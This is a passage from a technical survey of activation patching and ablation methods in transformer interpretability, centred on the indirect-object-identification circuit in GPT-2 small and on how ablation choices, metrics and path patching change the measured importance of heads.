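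The other prompt can be drawn at random from the same dataset, or it can be a counterfactual, which the researcher writes to match the clean prompt in everything but the property under study. Random prompts are easier to apply to a new task. Counterfactuals give a more controlled comparison, but researchers have to design them for each task, and for some behaviours no suitable counterfactual exists.

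### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that replacing a head's output can harm the model in two ways. One is deletion: the later layers lose information that they need. The other is spoofing: the new value carries information of its own, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or leaves it with a contradictory mixture that it never met in training. They want the score to measure deletion only, so they ask how well the model could have done without the component. Their replacement is the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least:

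```
a* = the constant a that minimises the average over prompts x of
     loss( prediction with the head's output set to a , normal prediction )
```

The experiments use KL divergence as the loss, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The search for a* starts from the mean and adjusts the constant by gradient descent. The head's importance is the average loss at a*.

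No replacement activation that ignores the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best constant. Zeros and the mean are constants, so the best constant does at least as well as either. Using the activation from a randomly drawn prompt amounts to choosing a constant at random, so its average loss is an average of those constants' losses and can't be lower than the smallest of them. The proof doesn't cover counterfactuals, because an activation from a matched prompt can carry information that the prompt shares with the clean one.

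Li and Janson tested the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on IOI, using prompts with three unrelated names as counterfactuals. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was this fraction of the loss under each other method:

| Replacement | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss | Rank correlation with the counterfactual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.1% | 0.590 |
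| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactuals | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Fitted constant | 100% | 0.907 |

The proof guarantees that the fitted constant does less damage than zeros, the mean or the random prompt, but not how much less. The size of the gap suggests that, for a typical component, most of the damage from those three methods comes from the inserted value rather than the removed information. Optimal ablation also gives the ranking closest to that of the counterfactual scores, although it needs no matched prompts.

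Optimal ablation still depends on a chosen alternative. A head that writes the same vector on every IOI prompt scores zero, however much the model relies on that vector. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain, since every possible value may convey at least weak information to later layers.

### What a corrupted prompt tests

With a value from another prompt, the choice of prompt determines which information the patch changes. Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions of one IOI sentence. Adapted to the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they look like this:

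| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Tom ... Tom | the names | a name repeats, and it first appears in second place |
| John and Mary ... Mary | which name is the answer | the answer still comes first |
| Mary and John ... Mary | which name is the answer, and its place | the opening clause, and the fact that a name repeats |
| Mary and John ... Anna | whether a name repeats | the opening clause |
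| Anna and Tom ... Peter | the names, and whether one repeats | the sentence template |

L3H0 is a duplicate token head that signals where the first "John" stands. On "Anna and Tom ... Tom" it should write nearly the same thing, because the repeated name is again the second name in the prompt. If L3H0 carries only this position, a patch from that prompt should barely change the logit difference. In "Mary and John ... Anna" the last name has no earlier copy, so a patch from that prompt removes the signal and the logit difference should fall. A head that carried the name itself would show an effect with both patches. L3H0's noising effect of 0.544 in the IOI measurements came from prompts like the one in the last row, which combine both changes.

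A corrupted prompt can also insert wrong information while removing the correct information. When Wang and colleagues gave the S-inhibition heads the wrong position, the logit difference fell to −0.99. The patch had replaced the pointer to "John" with a pointer to "Mary", which steers the name movers towards the wrong answer. A replacement with no pointer might have had a smaller effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the prompt for exploring a model, because these help identify what each component tracks. They recommend confirming a finished circuit with prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. A circuit tested only by changing names could pass even if it left out the heads that detect repetition.

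### Early evidence on corruption and output measures

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested how much these choices matter. They patched each head of GPT-2 small in the denoising direction on IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They corrupted the second "John" in one of two ways. Token replacement changed it to "Mary", which gives another valid IOI sentence. The other method added Gaussian noise to the token's embedding, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings, so that the resulting vector matched no word.

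For each output measure Zhang and Nanda tried, patching found different sets of heads under the two corruptions. All the detected heads belonged to the circuit of Wang and colleagues, but with the logit difference each method found only one of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", almost every technique found all three. This corruption removes the names that the name movers copy, which are still available in the corrupted run when only the second "John" is changed.

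Noise also appeared to break the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name. Token replacement kept this pattern but exchanged the roles of the names. Under noise, the name movers split their attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' contribution brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04 after token replacement but only to 0.49 after noise. Noise also gave L0H10, a duplicate token head, a negative effect on the task. Zhang and Nanda offer these results as tentative evidence that noise pushes the model into states it does not normally enter, and recommend token replacement where possible.

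The study also compared two metrics, the logit difference and the probability of the right name. Token replacement with the probability metric failed to detect L11H10, a negative name mover. The corrupted run gave the right name a probability of only 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03. L11H10's effect was −0.022, and detection required about −0.027. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and patching detected neither negative name mover by probability but still detected both by logit difference.

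The logit difference can also give a misleading score. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, considers a corrupted prompt that makes the other name correct, so the logit difference is −x on the corrupted prompt and x on the clean one. A patch that wiped out all the logits would bring the difference to zero and give a denoising score of 0.5, even though it restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

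### How a circuit's score moves

The same choices affect scores for whole circuits, which researchers usually test by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, 2024) found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same procedure. They then re-tested the IOI circuit, varying one choice at a time. The original score of 87 per cent came from mean-ablating heads, treating each token position separately.

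| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate the connections outside the circuit instead of the heads | substantially higher |
| Use values from another prompt instead of means | lower, though the difference was not statistically significant for connections |
| Ignore token positions when deciding what to ablate | lower |
| Compute the means from more prompts | higher |
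| Average the percentages instead of taking a percentage of the averages | substantially higher |

The model and the patch are unchanged in the last row. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit's average is 100% of the full model's. But the circuit's logit difference is 75% of the full model's on the first prompt and 200% on the second, and those percentages average 137.5%.

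Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions. Testing it in that form gave a median score well over 100 per cent, which means the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit reproduces the behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts.

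Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, and they demonstrate this on a Tracr model, whose correct program is known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only the token's position in the text, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with one from another prompt leaves this information intact, so the circuit needs the connection only when the replacement is zeros, which destroy the information. An earlier benchmark tested three search methods that used values from other prompts, but it defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, and the methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind of replacement as the methods, all three recovered it perfectly.

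Li and Janson interpret similar variation differently. Under counterfactual, mean and random-prompt ablation, they found IOI circuits with fewer connections than the manual circuit by Wang and colleagues and a loss 84 to 85 per cent lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the manual one had a loss only 29 per cent lower. Because careful manual work probably did find the important parts, they take this difference as a sign that the other methods exaggerate the loss through spoofing.

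That argument assumes that the manual circuit is good, which a circuit test is supposed to establish. Optimal ablation is arguably the right way to answer Li and Janson's question about how well the model can perform without a component. But a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all needs a replacement that removes constant information, and a constant fitted on IOI prompts can supply that information. Miller and colleagues' point therefore applies to optimal ablation as well.

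### Activations the model does not produce by itself

An activation taken from a real prompt can still put the model in an unnatural state, because its combination with the other activations may not occur on any real input. For example, when a researcher inserts L5H5's clean output into a run on three unrelated names, later layers receive a pointer to a repeated name even though no name in the sentence repeats.

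*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric version of this problem. If a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its top point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. For every shape except a box aligned with the axes, enough swaps of single coordinates will produce a point outside the shape.

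Grant and colleagues then measured how far altered activations diverge from natural ones under three common methods. One adds the average difference between two classes of activations. Another replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes activations as combinations of a few learned features. The third, Boundless DAS, learns which directions in an activation represent a variable and swaps only those. They plotted the natural and altered activations along their two main directions of variation, measured the straight-line distance between matching pairs, and computed the earth mover's distance between the two sets, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. For all three methods, the earth mover's distance was greater than when natural activations were compared with themselves. None of the methods replaces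 a head's whole output, so the results do not show how far an ordinary head patch moves activations from natural ones.

Divergence does not automatically invalidate a result. Grant and colleagues call it harmless to many claims when it lies in the behavioural null-space, the set of changes that leave the output of the later computation the same:

```
ψ(x + v) = ψ(x)   for every activation x under study
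```

Here v is the divergence and ψ is the later computation. Such a change can still mislead a researcher who makes claims about the steps inside ψ. Harmful divergence activates hidden pathways, parts of the network that stay inactive on natural inputs. In a small worked example, a patch moves an input from class B to class A, as intended, but through a unit that no natural member of class A activates, so the experiment appears to confirm a mechanism that the model does not use. A patch can also cause a dormant change, which has no visible effect in the contexts tested but alters behaviour in others.

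Their remedy adds a penalty while a method such as Boundless DAS learns its directions. The penalty pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations that have the same values of the variables. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the method's accuracy. A modified penalty, tested on synthetic data, cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent, and the learned directions transferred better to classes left out of training. However, Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless, and they warn that a smaller distance does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. The remedy also requires trainable parameters, which a patch that swaps a head's whole output does not have. With such a patch, the researcher can only choose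 a closer prompt or test the result in more contexts.

### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Patching every head at every token position requires a separate run for each. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates all of these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients. For denoising, the estimate is

```
estimated effect = (clean output − corrupted output) · gradient of the logit difference
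```

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. It assumes that the logit difference keeps changing at its initial rate all the way to the clean value. In the earlier example with Ψ(z) = z² and a corrupted stream of 0, the gradient at the start is 0, so the estimate is 0 although the true denoising effect is 0.25. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Nanda found the estimate good for head outputs but poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP, where a patch makes a larger change. It can also miss heads. *AtP* (2024) identifies two causes: attention weights so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient almost vanishes, and positive and negative effects that cancel.

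Several methods aim to correct the gradient-based estimates of attribution patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a variant that averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a different backward signal, which raised the correlation with real patching from 0.006 to 0.956 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on IOI. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes flagging unreliable estimates and using second derivatives to correct only those. Accuracy can also vary widely between models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), the correlation between the estimated and measured effects of layers was 0.946 in one robot-control model and 0.089 in the other. Nanda recommends attribution patching for finding candidates, which researchers should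 then patch directly.

### Scores that cannot be compared

Two published scores for a head are comparable only if the experiments used the same clean and corrupted prompts, token positions, direction of patching, output measure and kind of replacement. For example, Zhang and Nanda failed to detect two of the three name movers, but in later measurements all three had the largest denoising effects. These results do not contradict each other, because the first experiment changed only the second "John" and the later one changed every name.

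Normalising the scores does not solve the problem, because the gap between the clean and corrupted runs depends on the corruption. If a patch raises the logit difference by 0.7, it scores 0.2 when the gap is 3.5. Swapping names can double the gap, which reduces the score to 0.1. Researchers also can't compare Li and Janson's losses with logit differences. Those losses use KL divergence, which is never negative, so they can't distinguish a head that makes the right answer more likely from one that makes it less likely.

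Comparisons across tasks have the same problem. A head that scores 0.3 on IOI and 0.1 on the greater-than task is not necessarily three times as important for IOI, because the first score depends on a change of names and the second on a change of year. Similarly, a circuit that retains 87 per cent of a behaviour under mean ablation is not necessarily better than one that retains 80 per cent when the replacement values come from another prompt. A gradient estimate for one head is also not comparable with a measured patching effect for another, unless someone has checked the estimate in that model.

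Comparing heads within one experiment avoids these mismatches, but the ranking holds only for the replacement activation used in that experiment. Repeating the experiment with another replacement tests whether the ranking holds more widely. For example, L10H7 in GPT-2 small works against the right answer whether the corrupted prompt swaps the second name or replaces all three.

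## Separating a head's direct effect from its effect through later components

An ordinary patching score combines a head's effects along every route to the output. It therefore cannot show that the name mover L9H9 writes the answer, while the S-inhibition head L8H6 influences the heads that write it.

### Total, direct and mediated effects

A head's direct effect reaches the logits along the residual stream without passing through any later head or MLP. Its mediated effect passes through later components. A path effect is the part of the mediated effect that follows one specified route, such as from L8H6 through the queries of L9H9. The total effect includes the direct effect and all mediated routes.

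As before, let r be the clean bypass, and h and h' the head's clean and corrupted outputs. Let g(z) be the sum of everything the later heads and MLPs write when they receive the stream z, and let F compute the logit difference from the final stream. The clean run gives F(r + h + g(r + h)). Noising can change h in either or both of the places where it appears:

```
total:     F( r + h' + g(r + h') )
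direct:    F( r + h' + g(r + h ) )    later components still receive h
mediated:  F( r + h  + g(r + h') )    only later components receive h'
```

Each effect is measured as the drop in the output from its value in the clean run. The function F, which maps the final residual stream to the output, is linear except for the final layer normalisation, which divides the stream by its spread. If a researcher holds that divisor fixed, the direct and mediated effects add up exactly to the total effect. The effects of individual paths need not add up to the mediated effect, because two paths that meet in the same later component combine there non-linearly.

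### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution estimates a head's direct contribution from a single run, without a corrupted prompt:

```
contribution of h = ( u_Mary − u_John ) · h / σ
```

Here h is the head's output at the last token, u_Mary and u_John are the vectors that the final matrix uses to compute the two logits, and σ is the spread of the whole final stream. Layer normalisation also subtracts a mean and multiplies by learned weights, but these steps are linear, so researchers can build them into the model's matrices beforehand. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) does this in its study of the head L10H7. The contributions of all heads, MLPs and embeddings then add up to the logit difference, apart from a constant.

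The divisor σ depends on every component, so a head's computed contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose a head's output has a dot product of 12 with the direction u_Mary − u_John, the rest of the stream has a dot product of 30, and σ is 12. The logit difference is 42 / 12 = 3.5, and the head's contribution is 12 / 12 = 1. If removing the head also reduces σ to 10, the logit difference becomes 30 / 10 = 3, a drop of 0.5 rather than 1. Holding σ fixed makes the contributions add up to the logit difference, but it ignores the head's effect on how the other contributions are scaled.

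Wang and colleagues found over 500 samples that the more attention a name mover paid to a name, the more its output pointed towards that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. They left out the final normalisation when plotting this relationship, but report that attempts to approximate it gave similar plots.

Direct logit attribution measures a head's contribution relative to a head that writes nothing. To get the direct effect of a patch, a researcher subtracts the contribution of h' from that of h, using the same σ for both. Neither the contributions nor their difference includes the reactions of later components. If L9H9 raises the logit of "Mary" and L10H7 lowers it in response, direct logit attribution attributes the full increase to L9H9 and the decrease to L10H7.

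### Path patching

Path patching measures a chosen route by letting a head's corrupted output reach only some of the later components. Wang and colleagues choose a sender, which is the head under study, and one or more receivers, which can be the queries, keys or values of later heads or the final residual stream. Their procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the sender's output.
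2. Run the clean prompt and store the outputs of all heads.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's corrupted output in place. Freeze every other head at its clean output, but recompute the MLPs and layer normalisations. Record the values that the receivers would take in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the sender back at its clean value. Insert the recorded values at the receivers, recompute everything after them, and measure the drop in logit difference.

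Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks every sender-to-receiver route that passes through another head. Routes through MLPs stay open because the MLPs respond to the change. When the receiver is the final stream, Wang and colleagues call the result a direct effect on the logits, but it includes the head's effect through later MLPs. To isolate the narrower direct effect defined above, a researcher has to freeze the MLPs too.

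Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to the stream, this gives

```
output = f1( f0(x3) + x2 ) + f0(x1) + x0
```

The four copies of the input are normally identical. To test whether f1 uses the output of f0, a researcher replaces only x3 with the other prompt. A hypothesis lists the paths that matter, and the remaining paths receive the other prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the output stays the same.

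They tested the textbook account of induction heads in a model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The account says that a previous token head marks each token with the one before it, and an induction head uses these marks to find what followed the current token when it last appeared. The score compares the average absolute change in loss (the model's prediction error) with the change from corrupting every path through the two induction heads. The textbook paths explained 28.2 per cent. Adding paths that carry information about the current token through the first-layer heads raised this to 48.6 per cent, and letting the heads match several recent tokens raised it to 55.2 per cent. The remaining errors suggested that one of the two heads also raised the probability of words that had appeared earlier, whether or not the preceding words matched. Adding paths for this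 behaviour raised the score to 73.5 per cent.

### From the S-inhibition heads to the answer

The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work mainly through other heads. When Wang and colleagues patched each head's direct path to the final residual stream, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching L10H7 or L11H10 sharply raised it. None of these is an S-inhibition head.

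When the name movers' queries were the receivers, four heads stood out: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. Patching the paths from all four heads to those queries at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

Wang and colleagues show the path effects of single heads as heat maps and don't state their sizes in the text. The published numbers for these heads, such as the noising effect of 1.214 for L8H6, are total effects. When they patched all four heads with signals that pointed to the wrong name by both identity and position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the logit for "John" was now higher by almost as much as the logit for "Mary" had been. Since the heads have little direct effect on the logits, most of this change must pass through later heads.

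Even the mediated effect of L8H6 combines opposing effects. Its signal helps the name movers attend to "Mary", but the negative name movers also depend on it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that with L8H6 already ablated, the noising effect of L10H7 shrank from −1.25 to −0.62 and that of L11H10 from −0.83 to −0.41. In the total effect of L8H6, the harm through these heads offsets some of the benefit through the name movers.

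A head can also affect the same later head through two routes with opposing effects. The duplicate token heads L0H1 and L3H0 affect both the values and the keys of the S-inhibition heads, and Wang and colleagues found that the effect through the keys appeared to have the opposite sign. Patching the whole output of L3H0 cannot reveal this because it changes both routes together.

### Queries, keys, values and attention patterns

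Patching inside a head can separate the effect of where it attends from the effect of what it moves. Replacing the queries changes which keys score highly, and replacing the keys changes how well earlier positions match the queries. Both act through the attention pattern, which a researcher can also replace as a whole. Replacing the values changes what the head moves from each position without changing the pattern.

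Suppose the clean prompt is "Mary and John ... John", and the replacement activations come from "John and Mary ... John", where the answer is still "Mary" but comes second. Suppose also that a name mover head puts an attention weight of 0.6 on the answer and 0.2 on the other name in the opening clause. Copying "Mary" adds 5 to the logit difference per unit of attention, and copying "John" subtracts 5.

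| Replaced part | Weight on first and second name | Names collected | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6, 0.2 | Mary, John | 3 − 1 = +2 |
| Pattern | 0.2, 0.6 | Mary, John | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Values | 0.6, 0.2 | John, Mary | −3 + 1 = −2 |
| Whole output | 0.2, 0.6 | John, Mary | −1 + 3 = +2 |

Patching only the head's attention pattern or only its values reverses the head's contribution, but patching its whole output has no effect. A head can therefore score zero even when patching its pattern or its values separately has a large effect.

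Some newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, so patching those keys or values changes all of those heads. To limit each patch to one head, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) replaces each head's result just before the output matrix. The software it uses, TransformerLens, also makes a separate copy of the keys and values for each head, so researchers can patch them one head at a time.

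In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) used patches of this kind on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. Each image was a row of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and the question asked for the letter in a named shape. They copied activations from a source run into a target run with a different image and question, and chose the pairs so that each kind of transferred information would lead to a different letter. For example, if the target question asks about a star and the source question asks about a heart, a patch that transfers only the request should produce the letter inside the target image's heart.

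They ranked the model's 1,152 heads by patching them one at a time at the word naming the shape, then tested groups of the highest-ranked heads on 500 new pairs:

| Patch | Result |
|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | the request moved in 81.0% of cases |
| Image keys read by 8 heads | the arrangement of shapes moved in 83.1% |
| Both together | the location of the source's answer moved in 95.0% |
| Image values read by 16 heads | the answer stayed the same in 95.4% |

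The queries encode the requested shape, the keys encode which panel holds which shape, and the match between them selects a panel. According to Gandikota and colleagues, the values encode the panel's location, which is the same in both images, so replacing them changes nothing relevant. The last row therefore does not show that the values are unimportant.

Another group of 16 heads carries the location to the last token before the answer. Patching the values that these heads read moved the location in 87.5 per cent of cases. To isolate the route, Gandikota and colleagues patched the heads that find the panel but let only the 16 carrying heads read the result, leaving the rest of the run unchanged. The location still moved in 89.0 per cent of cases. When they left the first patch in place and gave the carrying heads their original values, the original answer returned in 99.8 per cent of cases.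 This is strong evidence for the route, but it concerns groups of heads and does not show how much any one of them carries.

### Copy suppression in L10H7

McDougall and colleagues tried to explain nearly everything one head does on ordinary web text, instead of its role in one task. They chose L10H7 in GPT-2 small, the negative name mover that lowers the logit of "Mary", and proposed that its main role is copy suppression. If earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. On IOI prompts, the name movers predict "Mary", a name already in the text, so the same mechanism explains why the head lowers the right answer's logit.

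The head's matrices fit this account. For 84.70 per cent of the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues built a query from a predicted token and compared it with keys for every token, the matching key scored highest for 95.72 per cent of the vocabulary.

To estimate how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, they removed everything else from its output. Of the vectors that L10H7 collects, one from each token it attends to, they kept those from the 5 per cent of tokens that the model most strongly predicted to come next, and replaced the others with their means. From each vector they kept, they retained only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from. They then compared this reduced head with a mean ablation of the head's direct effect:

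```
share explained = 1 − D_reduced / D_ablated
```

Each D is the average KL divergence between the altered prediction and the model's normal prediction. The result was 76.9 per cent, which means that if ablating the direct effect produced an average KL divergence of 0.100, using the reduced head would produce one of 0.0231. Restricting only which tokens the head could read from gave 95.2 per cent, and restricting only what it could write gave 81.1 per cent.

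The figure is a share of L10H7's direct effect, so it leaves out what the head does through later components. McDougall and colleagues found that most of the head's effect on loss was direct, and that the second negative name mover, L11H10, accounted for up to half of the indirect effect. The measurement also doesn't test whether copy suppression explains how strongly the head attends, because the reduced head keeps the real attention weights on the selected tokens. When they recomputed the attention from the predicted tokens alone, without restricting what the head writes, they recovered 25 per cent. Including related word forms and fitting a scale and offset for each token raised this to 61 per cent.

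By other measures, the reduced head recovers 82 per cent of the net change in loss but only 45 per cent of the average absolute change. Helpful and harmful changes cancel in the net figure, and L10H7 hurts the prediction almost as often as it helps. The test is also not very specific to copy suppression, since many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50 per cent, though L10H7 scored highest. The 76.9 per cent is still good evidence that copy suppression is the head's main direct role on web text, especially together with the evidence from the matrices, but it does not mean that 76.9 per cent of the computation inside L10H7 is understood.

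### Mixed states and the number of paths

Path patching also puts the model in a state that no prompt produces. When L8H6 is the sender and the name movers' queries are the receivers, those queries reflect L8H6's corrupted output while the residual stream still contains its clean output. *Input Swap Graphs* calls values in a patched run that appear on neither input "chimera activations". A path effect therefore measures a route's effect while the rest of the model is held in a particular state, and like an ordinary patching effect, it can include interaction with the bypass.

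Freezing other heads also prevents them from reacting as they normally would, so L9H9 can have one of the largest direct effects in the IOI circuit despite its small noising effect. The direct effect better measures what L9H9 writes towards the answer, but the total effect includes the other heads' reactions, so it better measures what the model loses without L9H9.

Redundancy causes a similar difficulty for tests of a set of paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical components. Any set of paths that includes a majority of the components passes the test perfectly, even though the omitted components have the same function. Passing shows that the chosen paths are sufficient on the tested prompts, but not that they are all the paths the model uses.

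Researchers can't test every path in a full-size model. To reach the end of GPT-2 small from L8H6, a signal must pass through three more layers. In each layer, it can go through one of 12 heads or bypass them all, which gives 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 routes. Allowing it to pass through or around each MLP raises the number to 35,152, without counting token positions or the difference between queries, keys and values. From the start of the model to the end, there are about 23 trillion routes, counting only those through or around the heads.

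In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) remove heads that seem irrelevant to the task before path patching. This cut the search space by 56 per cent on average and the computation by about 60 to 93 per cent, while the resulting circuits overlapped substantially with those from a full search. The method relies on the first step keeping the heads that matter.

Wang and colleagues limited the search by working backwards. They found the heads with large direct effects, then the heads that affect those heads' queries, and so on. They traced only the name movers' queries because the values seemed to copy the input tokens, and "Mary" appears too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. This search follows only the heads with large effects at each step, so it can miss a behaviour that many weak routes produce together.

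## Dividing an effect among several heads

To claim that "this head accounts for 30 per cent of the effect", a researcher must be able to divide the joint effect of several heads into shares. This is easy if the heads' separate effects add up to the joint effect, but in GPT-2 small they often don't. On IOI, noising the S-inhibition head L8H6 lowers the logit difference by 1.214, and noising the induction head L5H5 lowers it by 1.082, a sum of 2.296. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising both heads in the same run lowers it by only 1.793. L8H6 therefore accounts for 68 per cent of the joint effect if the researcher noises it first, but only 40 per cent (0.711) if they noise it after L5H5.

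Separate effects can also add up to less than the joint effect. On the greater-than task, replacing the output of the second layer's MLP with its mean lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and doing the same to the third layer's MLP lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the separate effects, 0.891.

### Joint patches and cross-interactions

A joint patch replaces the outputs of several heads in one run. Write N(A) for the noising effect of head A, and N(A, B) for the effect of noising A and B together. The cross-interaction is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects:

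```
x(A, B) = N(A, B) − N(A) − N(B)
        = (effect of noising A once B is already noised) − N(A)
```

Suppose each head contributes 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and nothing else changes between the prompts.

| Output | Noise A | Noise B | Noise both | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A OR B | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

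Cross-interactions have the opposite sign from a single head's interaction because they measure the same dependence with the subtraction reversed. In the AND case, head A has an interaction of +1 because its effect is larger when B is clean, and the pair has a cross-interaction of −1 because A's effect disappears once B is noised. In a real model the two values need not match in size, because a single head's interaction involves its whole bypass. For example, L8H6 and L5H5 have interactions of +1.236 and +1.062, but their cross-interaction is −0.503.

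Two heads that can replace each other, as in the OR case, have a joint effect larger than the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect is smaller than the sum for an AND pair, in which neither head can replace the other. Some studies nevertheless interpret any joint effect smaller than the sum as redundancy. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated attention heads and selected MLP units in several medical language models, and in one of them, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was about 24 per cent below the sum. The paper takes this as a sign that the heads and MLP units overlap, but notes that it is a single unreplicated measurement.

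With more than two heads, cross-interactions between pairs are not enough. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of noising any set of heads splits exactly into

```
N(set) = sum of N(head) over the heads in the set
       + sum of x(group) over every group of two or more heads in the set
```

For a group of three, x is the joint effect minus the three single effects and the three pair terms. It is calculated the same way for larger groups. If any one of three heads is enough to produce the behaviour, noising one or two of them has no effect, but noising all three removes it. All the single effects and pair terms are then 0 and the term for the group of three is 1, so testing every head and every pair would show no effect. Measuring every term is rarely possible, since the 26 heads of the IOI circuit form 325 pairs and about 67 million groups of two or more.

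A researcher who needs only the total for one head can get it more cheaply. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that

```
(effect of ablating A once set S is ablated) − (effect of ablating A alone)
     = sum of x over every group made of A and one or more heads of S
```

This takes two extra runs for each head, however large S is. Gong and colleagues use the change to search for backup heads. The total does not show which members of S are responsible, and its positive and negative terms can cancel.

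### Cross-interactions inside the IOI circuit

L5H5 produces a pointer that L8H6 carries to the last token. Once the pointer is gone, L8H6 has less to carry, so noising it does less further damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the cross-interaction between each of the four S-inhibition heads and each of the nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads that feed them. All 36 values were negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503 for L8H6 and L5H5.

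All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions. When L8H6 is already noised, the harm done by the negative name movers halves, which corresponds to cross-interactions of +0.630 for L10H7 and +0.420 for L11H10. The interaction with L10H7 is positive because L10H7's negative effect depends on L8H6 and moves towards zero when L8H6 is noised. The two heads do not duplicate each other, even though the sign is the same as in the OR case.

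The meaning of a cross-interaction's sign therefore depends on the signs of the single effects. If both heads help the task, a negative value suggests that one depends on the other, and a positive value suggests that they overlap. If one head helps and the other harms, a positive value can mean dependence. Ignoring the cross-interaction can also make a prediction badly wrong. For example, the single effects of L8H6 and L10H7 are 1.214 and −1.249, so adding them predicts almost no change from noising both heads, but the joint patch lowers the logit difference by 0.595.

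The individual noising effects of all 26 circuit heads add up to 5.66, but noising the heads together lowers the logit difference by 4.75. The cross-interactions therefore total −0.91, which is small only because large terms cancel. The 36 pairs in the chain contribute −3.49, and the eight pairs with negative name movers contribute +2.62.

### The circuit and the other 118 heads

The same arithmetic applies to sets of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues split the model's heads into two sets, those in the IOI circuit and the rest, and noised each set on the same 1,000 prompt pairs.

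| Heads noised | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Noising every head does less damage than noising the circuit alone, on average and on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The separate effects of noising the circuit and noising the other heads add up to 6.19, and the cross-interaction between the two sets is −2.52 (the rounded figures in the table give −2.51). While the circuit is intact, noising the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so as a group they help the model. Once the circuit is noised, noising them raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they then push the model towards the wrong name.

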